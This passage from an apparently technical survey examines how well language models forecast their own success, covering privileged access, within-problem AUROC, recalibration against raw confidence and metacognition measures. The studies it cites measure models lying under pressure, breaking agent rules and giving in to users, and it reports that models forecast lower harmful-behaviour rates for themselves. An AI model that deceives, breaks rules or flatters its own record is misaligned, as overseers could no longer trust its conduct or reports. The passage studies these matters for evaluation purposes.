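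Their method, CAST, uses the same categories to train the model. Each new call receives partial credit for its name, arguments, types, constraints and values, plus credit for an exact match. Training also penalises long reasoning, by an amount that depends on a separate measure of how hard the task was for the original model. On BFCLv2, a test of tool calls, Qwen2.5 7B reached 88.4% accuracy with CAST, compared with 83.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Its average reasoning length on part of the test fell from 237 to 175 tokens. Most of the remaining errors were in argument values.

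The study shows that detailed failure labels can help train a model, but it does not test whether anyone can forecast them. CAST derives each profile after the attempt, from a known correct call. When it assigns credit for a tool call, it also weights all the parts equally, regardless of how often each error occurred in the past.

These studies therefore provide little evidence that φ can be forecast. Jiang and colleagues come closest, but they did not forecast refusals or tool errors. Suvarna and colleagues sorted failures only after they happened, and Nan and colleagues needed ten answers to a question to diagnose the source of uncertainty. A developer can start with the shrunken share of each kind of failure in a cell and add features of the question only if they improve the forecasts on held-out records.

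## Checking whether a self-forecast reflects self-knowledge or question difficulty

A self-model can forecast success well without any information that is special to the target model. If it gives a proof a 30% chance of success, the low figure may simply reflect that most language models fail at such proofs. An accurate forecast has four possible sources, and a different comparison tests for each:

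| Possible source | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty shared by all models | Most models fail at long proofs | Forecast from the average results of other models |
| The record of past results | The log shows that this model often fails at geometry | Have another model make the same forecast from the same record |
| Surface features of the question | The text is long and full of symbols | Ask the same question about AI systems in general |
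| Information that only the target model can access | An internal sign that it has failed to recall a fact | Check whether the target model still has an advantage over the forecasts above |

Researchers call the last possibility privileged access.

Comparing repeated attempts at the same problem also helps control for question difficulty. The problem's difficulty, its wording and the model's record are the same for every attempt, so only information about the particular attempt can separate successes from failures. But this comparison misses some self-knowledge. If a model correctly reports before every attempt that it has never learned a fact, it gives the same forecast each time, so its AUROC among those attempts is 0.5. A forecast that does separate successes from failures also doesn't have to rely on private information, because another model can read the same reasoning.

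### Asking models to predict their own behaviour

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) applied most of these controls to 12 model configurations. Six were small or medium-sized models, and the rest were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. The nine evaluations covered behaviour such as demographic bias, giving in when a user disputes a correct answer, lying under pressure and breaking rules as an agent. The Capability evaluation measured accuracy on MMLU, so it comes closest to the self-model's p.

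Each evaluation has several conditions. In Capability, each condition is one MMLU subject, and the measured rate is the share of 20 questions that the model answers correctly. The forecaster predicts a rate for every condition, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 means they don't track the measured rates at all. Like AUROC, the correlation doesn't depend on whether the predictions are too high or too low overall.

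| Information given | Forecast | All evaluations | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The model's results on other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 | +0.10 |
| The model's results on other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | +0.28 | +0.19 |
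| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | +0.24 | +0.43 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 | +0.40 |
| The exact test questions | Average of other models' forecasts about themselves | +0.35 | +0.62 |
| Other models' measured results | Their average | +0.53 | +0.83 |

The two rows that use the model's own results cover eight of the nine evaluations.

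The forecasts improved when the model had more information, but not when it was asked about itself. With the exact questions shown, the self-forecast scored 0.03 lower than the forecast about AI agents in general, with a 95% interval from 0.10 lower to 0.03 higher, so any real advantage from asking about the model itself is probably very small.

A model might answer the general question by imagining what it would do, which would hide its self-knowledge. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the instructions without the word "you". On five evaluations, every version of the question that showed the test items scored between +0.32 and +0.38.

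The average of other models' forecasts did better than the model's own, at +0.35 against +0.24. Part of that lead may come from averaging, which reduces the noise in individual forecasts. Scoring one model's forecasts against another model's behaviour avoids this problem. The forecasts correlated at +0.27 with the behaviour of the model that made them and at +0.25 with the behaviour of other models. Reading its own record didn't help a model either. When the six smaller models read each other's past results, they predicted themselves no better than the others.

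#### How much self-knowledge was there to find?

A model cannot show self-knowledge on a task where all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of the variation between conditions that is specific to one model as

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average of the other models' rates. The noise ceiling c is the highest correlation any forecaster could reach, given the chance error in the measured rates. For example, if r is 0.83 and c is 0.85, the share is 0.05.

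On Capability the share was only about 0.04, because the models mostly found the same subjects hard. The lack of a self-advantage there is therefore weak evidence about whether models have self-knowledge. On a test of whether agents break an airline's rules, the share was about 0.97, so a model's failure to predict itself is more informative. But that test had only seven conditions per model, and the forecaster saw only the start of a long interaction.

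The 0.04 figure also applies to whole subjects. Two models with the same accuracy in chemistry may get different questions wrong, so there may be more to know about individual questions.

To forecast its accuracy, a model has to predict its answer and judge whether that answer is right. Even with perfect access to its own internal states, it could still be wrong about whether its answer is correct.

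#### What was specific to the model

When the questions were shown, the model's self-forecasts still had a correlation of +0.12 with its behaviour after accounting for the average behaviour of other models. Most of this correlation came from the tests of demographic bias and of giving in to users. It may reflect self-knowledge, or the forecasts may contain general information about the questions that the average of the other models lacks. On Capability, an apparent self-advantage of 0.17 in the development data shrank to 0.03 in the final test data.

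Asking models about "you" rather than AI agents in general did change the overall level of their forecasts. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. On Capability, where a high rate is good, they predicted 7 points higher for themselves. When models saw the exact questions, these differences shrank to 9 and 2 points. The larger models were not detectably better at plain self-report, but the interval was wide enough to include a modest improvement.

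### Training models to predict their own outputs

Two years earlier, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, had found a clear self-advantage. They fine-tuned one model on facts about its own behaviour and a second model on the same facts about the first. In a typical question, the model saw the beginning of a list of animals and had to give the second character of the word it would write next. It could not write out any reasoning. The test used the same kinds of question as the training, but with new datasets.

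| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Its own accuracy | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability cannot explain both results. A shortage of training data doesn't explain them either, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

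Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised its old behaviour would have matched the old behaviour more often.

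The advantage disappeared on other tasks. Models could not predict the length of their responses or the name of the main character in a story they would write. In predicting whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from a user, Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. While processing the question, a model may work out the answer it would give and then identify its second character. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that such a model could succeed without monitoring its own processes. Self-simulation would also explain the failure on long responses, which a model can't work out before it starts writing.

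Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training on four newer models. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting its individual outputs rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. But the correlation between its plain self-reports and its behaviour across conditions barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19. Models trained on their own rates of behaviour instead learned to predict those rates, but the training also changed their behaviour, so some of the predictions partly described the model as it had been before training.

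### Using confidence to make a decision

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) used two games to test whether models act on internal signs of confidence, rather than asking them to describe themselves.

In the Delegate Game, a model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, aiming to get as many right answers as possible for the team. The prompt includes the teammate's results on earlier questions. A separate test shows which questions the model gets right on its own. If the model can use its confidence, it should tend to delegate the questions it would get wrong.

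Visible signs of difficulty could produce the same pattern, so Ackerman controlled for topic, question length, the share of non-alphabetic characters and, for one question set, human difficulty ratings. For some models, the controls also included the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Across 17 models and four question sets, the correlation between success and the decision to answer was at most 0.3 after these controls. For models that reveal token probabilities, Ackerman also compared decisions with the model's uncertainty among the answer options, and found a correlation of up to almost 0.5. The models therefore made some use of a confidence signal, but the signal separated right from wrong answers poorly, which is one reason their decisions correlated only weakly with success.

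This ability rarely improved the team's score. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than both always answering and always delegating, by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, even though they were better than average at them. OpenAI's models also tended not to delegate.

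The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate which answer it would give. The model sees a question again, is told that its earlier answer was wrong, and is asked to choose a different one. It isn't shown the earlier answer, so it has to work out what it would normally say. Ackerman compared the results with a neutral version in which the earlier answer had been "lost in transmission". Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Random choice, picking implausible options and added noise could not explain the changes made by GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on either of the two multiple-choice sets.

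The main analysis of the Delegate Game did not control for how other models did on each question. Some questions are hard for most models for reasons that topic and length don't capture, and that shared difficulty could explain part of the correlation. The game therefore supports the claim that models use internal confidence more strongly than the claim that this confidence contains information unavailable to other models.

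### Comparing forecasts of correctness

The most relevant test of a self-model is whether a model predicts its own correctness better than another model does. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to forecast from the question alone whether an MMLU answer would be right. Llama's forecasts about its own answers were correct 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's forecasts about Llama's answers were about as accurate, at 78.2%.

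These two percentages are weak evidence on their own. Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so always forecasting success would have done about as well. The percentages also depend only on whether each forecast is above or below 50%, so they may not show a difference in how well the two models rank questions.

When the forecasters were shown the answers, Qwen predicted both its own and Llama's correctness better than Llama did. Qwen is also the stronger model on MMLU, so a forecaster's ability to judge an answer appears to matter more than whether it wrote that answer.

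#### How agreement between models can hide self-knowledge

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested privileged access with probes on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each probe read one model's activations at the end of the question, before any answer, and learned to predict the correctness of either that model or one of the other two.

On the full test sets in mathematics, probes on another model's activations predicted the target model's success as well as probes on the target's own activations. On factual questions, this was true for two of the three target models. This does not rule out self-knowledge, because the models had the same result, right or wrong, on about 80% of factual questions. A forecaster given only Llama's results could therefore predict Qwen's correctly about 80% of the time.

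Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the target model's own activations now gave better forecasts in all nine comparisons, with an advantage of about 5%. On mathematics questions, they still had no advantage. One plausible reason is that a model may have recalled or failed to recall a fact by the time it finishes reading the question, while success in mathematics depends on steps it hasn't taken yet.

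This selection of questions puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage, because any signs of that model's own success in its activations always point to the wrong result. The measured gap may therefore exaggerate what the target model's activations add. But such signs would also be specific to one model, so the result still suggests that activations contain some private information about factual recall. A deployed system can't select these questions in advance, because identifying them requires both models' results.

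### Why the studies disagree

The studies asked for predictions of different things. Binder and colleagues asked about a short output, which a model may be able to work out while it reads the question. Correctness also depends on facts about the world. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and finds that activations improved forecasts of correctness by about three percentage points or less over the best forecast from prompt features. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single pass through the model contains a third kind of target, the rate of a behaviour across many situations.

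The choice of tasks also matters, because a model can only have an advantage in predicting itself where models behave differently. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks chosen because models respond to them differently, such as predicting which word will appear at a certain position in their answer. Without special training, models predicted their own responses better on average than other models predicted them. MMLU accuracy by subject leaves little room for this advantage, since most models do worst on the same subjects.

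Even when the same kind of comparison shows a self-advantage, its cause can be unclear. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objection from Song and colleagues, who found that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones. Every model is most similar to itself, and they found no self-advantage beyond what this similarity explains. If so, a developer could get almost equally good forecasts from a close relative of the target model.

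Newer evidence for self-knowledge is mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's answers. Each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) replaced models' explanations of their answers with explanations from other models that had given the same answers. The models' own explanations were more useful for predicting their behaviour, even when the replacements came from stronger models.

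### Testing forecasts among attempts at the same problem

A separate question is whether forecasts made during an attempt contain information about how that attempt is going. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks. An agent attempts each task ten times, solving the first nine times and the second once. A forecaster predicts each attempt's chance of success using only its task's success rate, 0.9 or 0.1, without looking at the attempt.

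There are ten successes and ten failures, which make 100 pairs:

| Success from | Failure from | Pairs | Credit towards AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Hard task | 81 | 81 |
| Hard task | Easy task | 1 | 0 |
| Same task | Same task | 18 | 9 |

The AUROC is 90/100, or 0.90. Among attempts at the same task it is only 0.50.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula:

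pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems

Here λ is the share of success-failure pairs that come from the same problem, which is 0.18 in the example. If a test set has only one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and the pooled AUROC provides no direct evidence about whether a forecaster can tell successful attempts from failed ones on the same problem.

Bulut measured how well problem difficulty alone predicts whether an answer is correct, using 192,315 answers from DeepSeek-R1. The forecast for each attempt was the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem, and there was usually only one other attempt. These forecasts reached an AUROC of 0.873 without using the question or the reasoning. Published AUROCs for probes of reasoning models range from 0.79 to 0.95.

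#### A published probe tested within problems

Bulut then reconstructed a probe that Joey David had published in 2025, which predicts success from a model's activations after only four tokens of reasoning. David had reported an AUROC of 0.84. Bulut used 128 competition problems with 256 attempts each by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. On a sample of attempts from all the problems, the reconstructed probe had an AUROC of 0.849.

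Bulut tested the same probe within problems, using the 22 problems with enough successes and failures. These contained 94% of all the failures. The probe's AUROC was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527), and it was also indistinguishable from chance at nine later points, up to 512 tokens into the reasoning. The probe had mainly learned which problems the model tends to fail.

This does not show whether the probe had access to self-knowledge. A problem that is hard only for this model is equally hard on every attempt, so the within-problem test removes information about model-specific difficulty as well as general difficulty. Testing for self-knowledge would require comparing the probe with one that reads another model's activations, as Ashuach and colleagues did.

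A probe trained specifically to find information about individual attempts found some, reaching an AUROC of 0.556 after 32 tokens. Most of the signal came from three problems with few failures. On two of these, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning. A developer could detect this from length alone once the attempt ended.

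*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found a stronger signal by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question after 48 tokens. A probe identified the right attempt in 76% of the 185 pairs where the wrong attempt settled on an answer first, but in only 52% of the other 52 pairs. The probe may therefore have detected that an attempt was about to settle on an answer early, which often accompanies an error.

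The same problem affects forecasts for agents. In the datasets Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, more than 99.93% of success-failure pairs came from different tasks or different models. Forecasting from past success rates alone gave a pooled AUROC of up to 0.945. Monitors that read the agent's actions or activations had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run when compared on attempts by the same model at the same task.

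### What this means for a useful forecast

Whether a forecast needs to reflect self-knowledge depends on the decision it informs. In the contract example, the low forecast for the hundred-page agreement is a good reason to send it to a lawyer, even if most other models would struggle with it too. Because models often struggle with the same tasks, other models' results also help with forecasting when the target model's own log is short.

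Choosing between models or strategies requires a record of where their results differ. For factual questions, the target model's activations may help, but the results on full test sets suggest that the gain will usually be small.

A system that decides whether to stop an attempt needs information about that attempt. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that stopping runs early saves enough computation to be worthwhile only when the AUROC within tasks reaches about 0.84 to 0.93. Developers of such a system should collect several attempts per task and measure the within-task AUROC directly. A high pooled AUROC better supports using the forecasts to decide how much computation each task gets.

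Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that the forecaster does not have to be the target model. If a developer has no graded outcomes and can only ask a model for a prediction, asking about AI systems in general gives about as accurate an answer as asking the model about itself, and a less flattering one when the behaviour is harmful.

Privileged access could be more valuable after an update, when old results may no longer apply. In a study by Binder and colleagues, GPT-4o's predictions about itself partly followed a change in its behaviour without new training on self-prediction. But GPT-4o was predicting short outputs, not whether its answers were correct, so a developer still needs new graded answers to find out whether a self-model works for the updated version.

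## Testing the forecast against the model's raw confidence

A self-model needs graded outcomes, training and regular updates, while the target model's raw confidence often takes little extra work to obtain. A fair test of whether the self-model is worth building compares its forecasts with raw confidence scores that have been recalibrated on the same logged outcomes.

### The procedure

1. Set aside some questions for testing, together with all their attempts. Also set aside a few task families completely.
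2. Collect both signals for the same attempts and at the same point, either before or after the answer.
3. Recalibrate both signals on the same graded outcomes, using none of the test questions.
4. Fit a third score that combines the two signals.
5. Measure all three scores over the whole test set and within each cell.
6. Report the differences between the scores, with intervals calculated by resampling whole questions.

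If attempts at the same question appear in both the training and test data, a self-model can do well by memorising which questions the model fails. Testing it on whole task families left out of training shows whether it has learned more than the success rates of familiar tasks.

Comparing methods on the same attempts is harder when a system samples several answers. In *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026) sampled six answers per question from two models that accept text, images and sound. Every method was meant to score the most common answer, but when answers tied, each method broke the tie with its own score. Ties occurred on 29% of questions for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, so the methods may have scored different answers on those questions.

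The right baseline depends on whether the forecast is made before or after the model answers. A self-model that reads only the question should be compared with a percentage the model states before answering, and a correctness model should be compared with P(True) or agreement among samples.

Recalibration can remove most of the difference in calibration between two scores. Ghinassi and colleagues first rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1. Agreement among Gemini's answers then had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.292, and a score based on another model's internal states had an ECE of 0.632. After they fitted Platt scaling to each score on separate questions, the ECEs fell to 0.059 and 0.013. The fit can also reveal when a higher score means an answer is less likely to be correct. On audio questions, the fitted slope was negative because Gemini's answers agreed slightly more often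 when they were wrong.

A simple way to combine the signals is logistic regression:

log-odds of success = b + w₁ × log-odds(self-model) + w₂ × log-odds(raw confidence)

If w₁ is close to zero, the self-model adds almost nothing to the raw confidence. The developer should fit the weights on questions the self-model did not train on, because its forecasts for its training questions are unrealistically accurate.

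Software computes the interval for the difference between two scores by resampling whole questions, with all their attempts, and recalculating the difference each time. Suvarna and colleagues resampled tasks in the same way. Two scores are often good or bad on the same questions, so the interval for their difference can exclude zero even when their separate intervals overlap.

Reshuffling the same questions understates how much a result would vary with different questions. Ghinassi and colleagues repeated their evaluation on 100 random splits, and the AUROC for agreement among Gemini's answers varied by about 0.01 either way. Resampling the questions gave a margin of about 0.02. Their main significance tests compare the 100 repeats, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

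Bulut ran a test of this kind with all the rules fixed in advance. One forecaster used the problem's topic, its difficulty for people and features of its text. A second also used 15 measurements of the model's uncertainty and activations over the first 512 tokens. On 17 held-out problems attempted by two small models, the first forecaster had an AUROC of 0.83 and the second 0.85, with an interval for the difference of −0.05 to +0.17. The test had too few problems to show whether the added measurements were useless or valuable.

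### How a self-model can win overall and lose in every domain

Take an invented test set with 100 attempts in each of two domains, all at different questions. The target model gets 90 right in domain A and 50 right in domain B. The self-model forecasts 0.9 for every attempt in A and 0.5 for every attempt in B. The raw confidence has only two levels, and in both domains it is high for 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones:

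| Raw confidence | A, right | A, wrong | B, right | B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 63 | 3 | 35 | 15 |
| Low | 27 | 7 | 15 | 35 |
| **All** | **90** | **10** | **50** | **50** |

The 140 successes and 60 failures make 8,400 pairs. The table shows how many points each score earns from them, with half a point for a tie:

| Success from | Failure from | Pairs | Self-model | Raw confidence | Combined |
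|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 900 | 450 | 630 | 630 |
| B | B | 2,500 | 1,250 | 1,750 | 1,750 |
| A | B | 4,500 | 4,500 | 3,150 | 4,500 |
| B | A | 500 | 0 | 350 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **8,400** | **6,200** | **5,880** | **6,880** |
| **Pooled AUROC** | | | **0.738** | **0.700** | **0.819** |
| **AUROC within A and within B** | | | **0.50** | **0.70** | **0.70** |

The self-model has the higher pooled AUROC, but its lead comes entirely from pairs that cross domains, where it scores 90%. Within either domain it does no better than chance, so it would not help a user who works only in domain B.

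The combined score uses the success rate for each domain and confidence level:

| Raw confidence | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|
| High | 63 of 66 (0.95) | 35 of 50 (0.70) |
| Low | 27 of 34 (0.79) | 15 of 50 (0.30) |

In both domains, high confidence multiplies the odds of success by 7/3 and low confidence multiplies them by 3/7, so the logistic formula fits these rates exactly. The combination matches the self-model at ranking attempts across domains and matches the raw confidence at ranking them within a domain.

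In this example, a developer could get the same result without a self-model by recalibrating the raw confidence separately in each domain. So the comparison should include a fourth score that combines raw confidence with the cell's success rate. If the self-model can't beat that score, it adds no useful information about individual questions.

With 200 attempts, the self-model's lead of 0.038 over the raw confidence has a 95% interval from about −0.05 to +0.13, so it could be due to chance. The combined score's lead of 0.119 has an interval from about +0.05 to +0.19. If the 200 attempts came from only 50 questions, and all four attempts at each question had the same outcome, both intervals would be about twice as wide.

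Results within a single domain are less certain still. Domain A has only ten errors, so its AUROC of 0.70 for raw confidence could plausibly be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.85. Like many cells in Cacioli's Atlas, it has too few errors to be judged alone. Pooling the within-cell pairs from all cells gives a steadier estimate.

#### The same reversal with real models

Ghinassi and colleagues found such reversals on UNO-Bench, which has 3,730 questions in four subsets. Accuracy ranged from about 40% on open questions that combine media to over 80% on questions about images. In one method, they asked the open model MiniCPM-o 4.5 for the probability that its answer was right. With all questions pooled, this stated probability had an AUROC of 0.698, compared with 0.650 for the researchers' own score, which measures how closely the reasoning steps relate to one another and to the images or sound. When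 AUROC was averaged over the four subsets instead, their score was slightly ahead, at 0.660 to 0.656. Much of the stated probability's pooled lead came from its being higher on easier subsets.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) found a similar drop when it compared attempts at the same question. The logit gap, a measure of certainty taken from the model's token scores, had a pooled AUROC of 0.799 but only 0.583 within questions.

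### Splitting the Brier score

A full comparison also needs the Brier score, which Murphy's identity splits into calibration error (the reliability term) minus resolution plus base-rate uncertainty. To calculate the first two, group the attempts by forecast, so that group k has nₖ of the N attempts, a forecast fₖ and a success rate oₖ. With a as the overall success rate,

calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N) × (fₖ − oₖ)²

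resolution = Σ (nₖ/N) × (oₖ − a)²

Base-rate uncertainty, a(1 − a), is the same for every score tested on the same attempts. But it changes with accuracy, a, so one target model may have a lower Brier score than another only because it answers more questions correctly.

Suppose that in the two-domain example the target model states 95% for high confidence and 80% for low:

| Score | Calibration error | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
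|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence, as stated | 0.044 | 0.029 | 0.210 | 0.225 |
| Raw confidence, recalibrated | 0 | 0.029 | 0.210 | 0.181 |
| Self-model | 0 | 0.040 | 0.210 | 0.170 |
| Combined | 0 | 0.063 | 0.210 | 0.147 |

The self-model outperforms the model's stated confidence by 0.055, but recalibrating that confidence reduces the lead to 0.011. A developer who skips recalibration would credit the self-model with the other 0.044, which can be gained from a correction that needs only two numbers, one for each confidence level.

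Resolution over the whole test set can mislead in the same way as pooled AUROC. The self-model has a resolution of 0.040, all of which comes from the difference between the two domains. The combined score gets the same 0.040 from that difference, plus 0.023 from telling right answers from wrong ones within domains.

The identity is exact when every attempt in a group has the same forecast. If forecasts are continuous, the developer has to group them into bins, and the identity holds only approximately. Small bins inflate both resolution and calibration error.

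### Comparing errors at the same coverage

A system that accepts only its most trusted answers has a coverage, the share of answers it accepts, and a risk, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Lowering the acceptance threshold one step at a time gives a risk-coverage curve. These are points on the curves for the two-domain example, with ties broken at random:

| Coverage | Risk, self-model | Risk, raw confidence | Risk, combined |
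|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 10.0% | 15.5% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 10.0% | 15.5% | 10.0% |
| 58% | 15.5% | 15.5% | 12.8% |
| 75% | 23.3% | 23.3% | 16.7% |
| 100% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |

At 50% coverage the combination is no better than the self-model, because both accept all of domain A and reject all of domain B. It helps at 33%, where it can leave out the doubtful answers in A, and at 75%, where it can pick the better half of B. A summary such as the area under the curve hides these differences, so a developer who knows the required coverage should compare the scores at that coverage.

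Comparing two methods' error rates at different coverage (the share of questions answered) can reverse which one looks better. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) let models decline hard questions after rating either their confidence or the effort they expected to need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 39.4% of its accepted questions right after rating effort and 35.2% after rating confidence. But on a set of very hard mathematics questions, it declined 67% after rating effort and 36% after rating confidence.

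The researchers also ranked the questions by each rating and averaged accuracy over all coverage levels. Confidence did better than effort for Claude, at 0.517 against 0.490, and for four of the six models tested. Effort had been the stronger signal for most models when they gave the ratings after answering, so the result can also depend on when the ratings are given.

### When meta-d′ and its ratio apply

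The scores so far compare two signals from one model on one set of attempts. Comparing the confidence of different models, or of one model on different tasks, is harder because AUROC tends to be higher on easier tasks. Psychologists handle this with meta-d′, a measure from signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer separates two kinds of stimulus.

Suppose a model has to label sentences as positive or negative. The hit rate is the share of positive sentences it labels positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences it labels positive. Its sensitivity is

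d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. A hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% give a d′ of 1.0 − (−1.0) = 2.0.

The model then rates its confidence in each label. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce confidence ratings that separate right from wrong labels as well as the model's do. If meta-d′ is 1.5, the ratio meta-d′/d′ is 0.75, so the model's ratings reflect less of the available information than an ideal observer's would. A ratio of 1 is optimal for an observer with no further evidence.

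*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied the method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. With 10,000 to 20,000 trials per task, the ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90.

AUROC largely followed task difficulty, with a rank correlation of 0.9 between AUROC and d′. In one comparison, Mistral on speech and writing had a higher ratio than DeepSeek on sentiment but a lower AUROC, because its task was harder.

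The standard method requires a choice between two options, followed by a confidence rating. It assumes that the evidence for each option follows a bell curve of the same width, and that the rating uses the same evidence as the choice. A correctness model that also uses other knowledge breaks the second assumption and could have a ratio above 1. A developer comparing a self-model with raw confidence on the same attempts doesn't need the ratio, because the target model's accuracy is the same for both.

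Open-ended questions have no such pair of options. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) used the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ on trivia answers but later withdrew it. Treating "right" and "wrong" as the two options means d′ and meta-d′ are both calculated from the same table of correctness and confidence, which forces their ratio close to 1. The remaining differences between models almost exactly followed the relative spread of confidence among right and wrong answers. Servajean and Servajean say this relabelling is possible but warn that its assumptions may not hold.

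The replacement is a measure of information:

information ratio = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

H is the entropy of the outcomes, the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before anyone sees the confidence. I is the mutual information, the amount by which the confidence reduces that uncertainty. The ratio I/H is 0 if the confidence is uninformative and 1 if it determines every outcome. In the two-domain example, the raw confidence scores 0.11, the self-model 0.17 and the combination 0.26. This measure doesn't require a pair of options or assume bell curves, but when calculated over mixed domains it also favours a self-model that only distinguishes the domains.

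### A ranking created by the grader

Cacioli applied the information ratio to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using length-normalised token probability as the measure of confidence. Each model answered 8,000 trivia and search questions at seven temperatures, for 224,000 answers across the four models. An earlier version of the paper reported that the less accurate a model was on the trivia set, TriviaQA, the more informative its confidence was. Mistral 7B had the lowest accuracy and the highest information ratio.

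The pattern depended on faulty grading software. The software accepted an answer only if it matched or closely resembled a listed one, so it rejected correct answers inside longer sentences. Human graders checked 1,200 answers and found that the software had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Accepting any response that contained a listed answer raised the software's agreement with the human graders from 76% to 86%.

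| Model | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Information ratio, before | Information ratio, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.276 | 0.263 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.143 | 0.151 |

Mistral fell from first to third. The rank correlation between accuracy and information weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA and was zero on the second question set. The paper still describes Gemma 2 as the least informative model on both sets, but in its own results Mistral scores lower on the second, with 0.085 compared to Gemma 2's 0.108.

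Mistral's AUROC also fell, from 0.855 to 0.792. One plausible explanation is that its longer answers had lower token probability and the grader marked them wrong more often. The confidence would then have partly predicted the grader's mistakes.

More informative confidence was still linked to better selection after the correction. Keeping only the half of each model's answers with the highest token probability raised accuracy by 26 points for the Llama base model and by 17 for Gemma. Llama 3 instruct was less accurate than Gemma overall but more accurate at this coverage, with 82.8% against 80.1%. AUROC, which is simpler than the information ratio, ranks the four models in the same order and would have led to the same conclusion.

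The corrected grades are imperfect. In a further check of 630 responses, 18% of the answers that the new grader rejected were right, and this rate varied between models by a factor of 2.4. Good overall agreement can hide such differences. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) examined a grader that agreed with reference labels on 92% of 288 responses. Its false-positive rate was 3% under one prompt and 33% under another, although the difference could be due to chance because there were so few responses per prompt.

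A faulty grader can inflate a self-model's test score more than it inflates the score for raw confidence. If the self-model trains on grades that penalise long answers, it can learn to forecast failure for long answers, and a test with the same grader will score those forecasts as accurate. Developers should therefore have people check a sample of the test grades for each model, strategy and answer length.

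### Self-rated effort and ability

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested whether other self-ratings predict success better than stated confidence does. Twelve models worked on 38 tasks from eight domains, including programming, science and understanding people. After each answer, the model rated seven things from 1 to 10: its effort, understanding, ability and confidence, how pleasant the task was, and how the task affected its goals and self-esteem. A low effort rating counts as a forecast of success.

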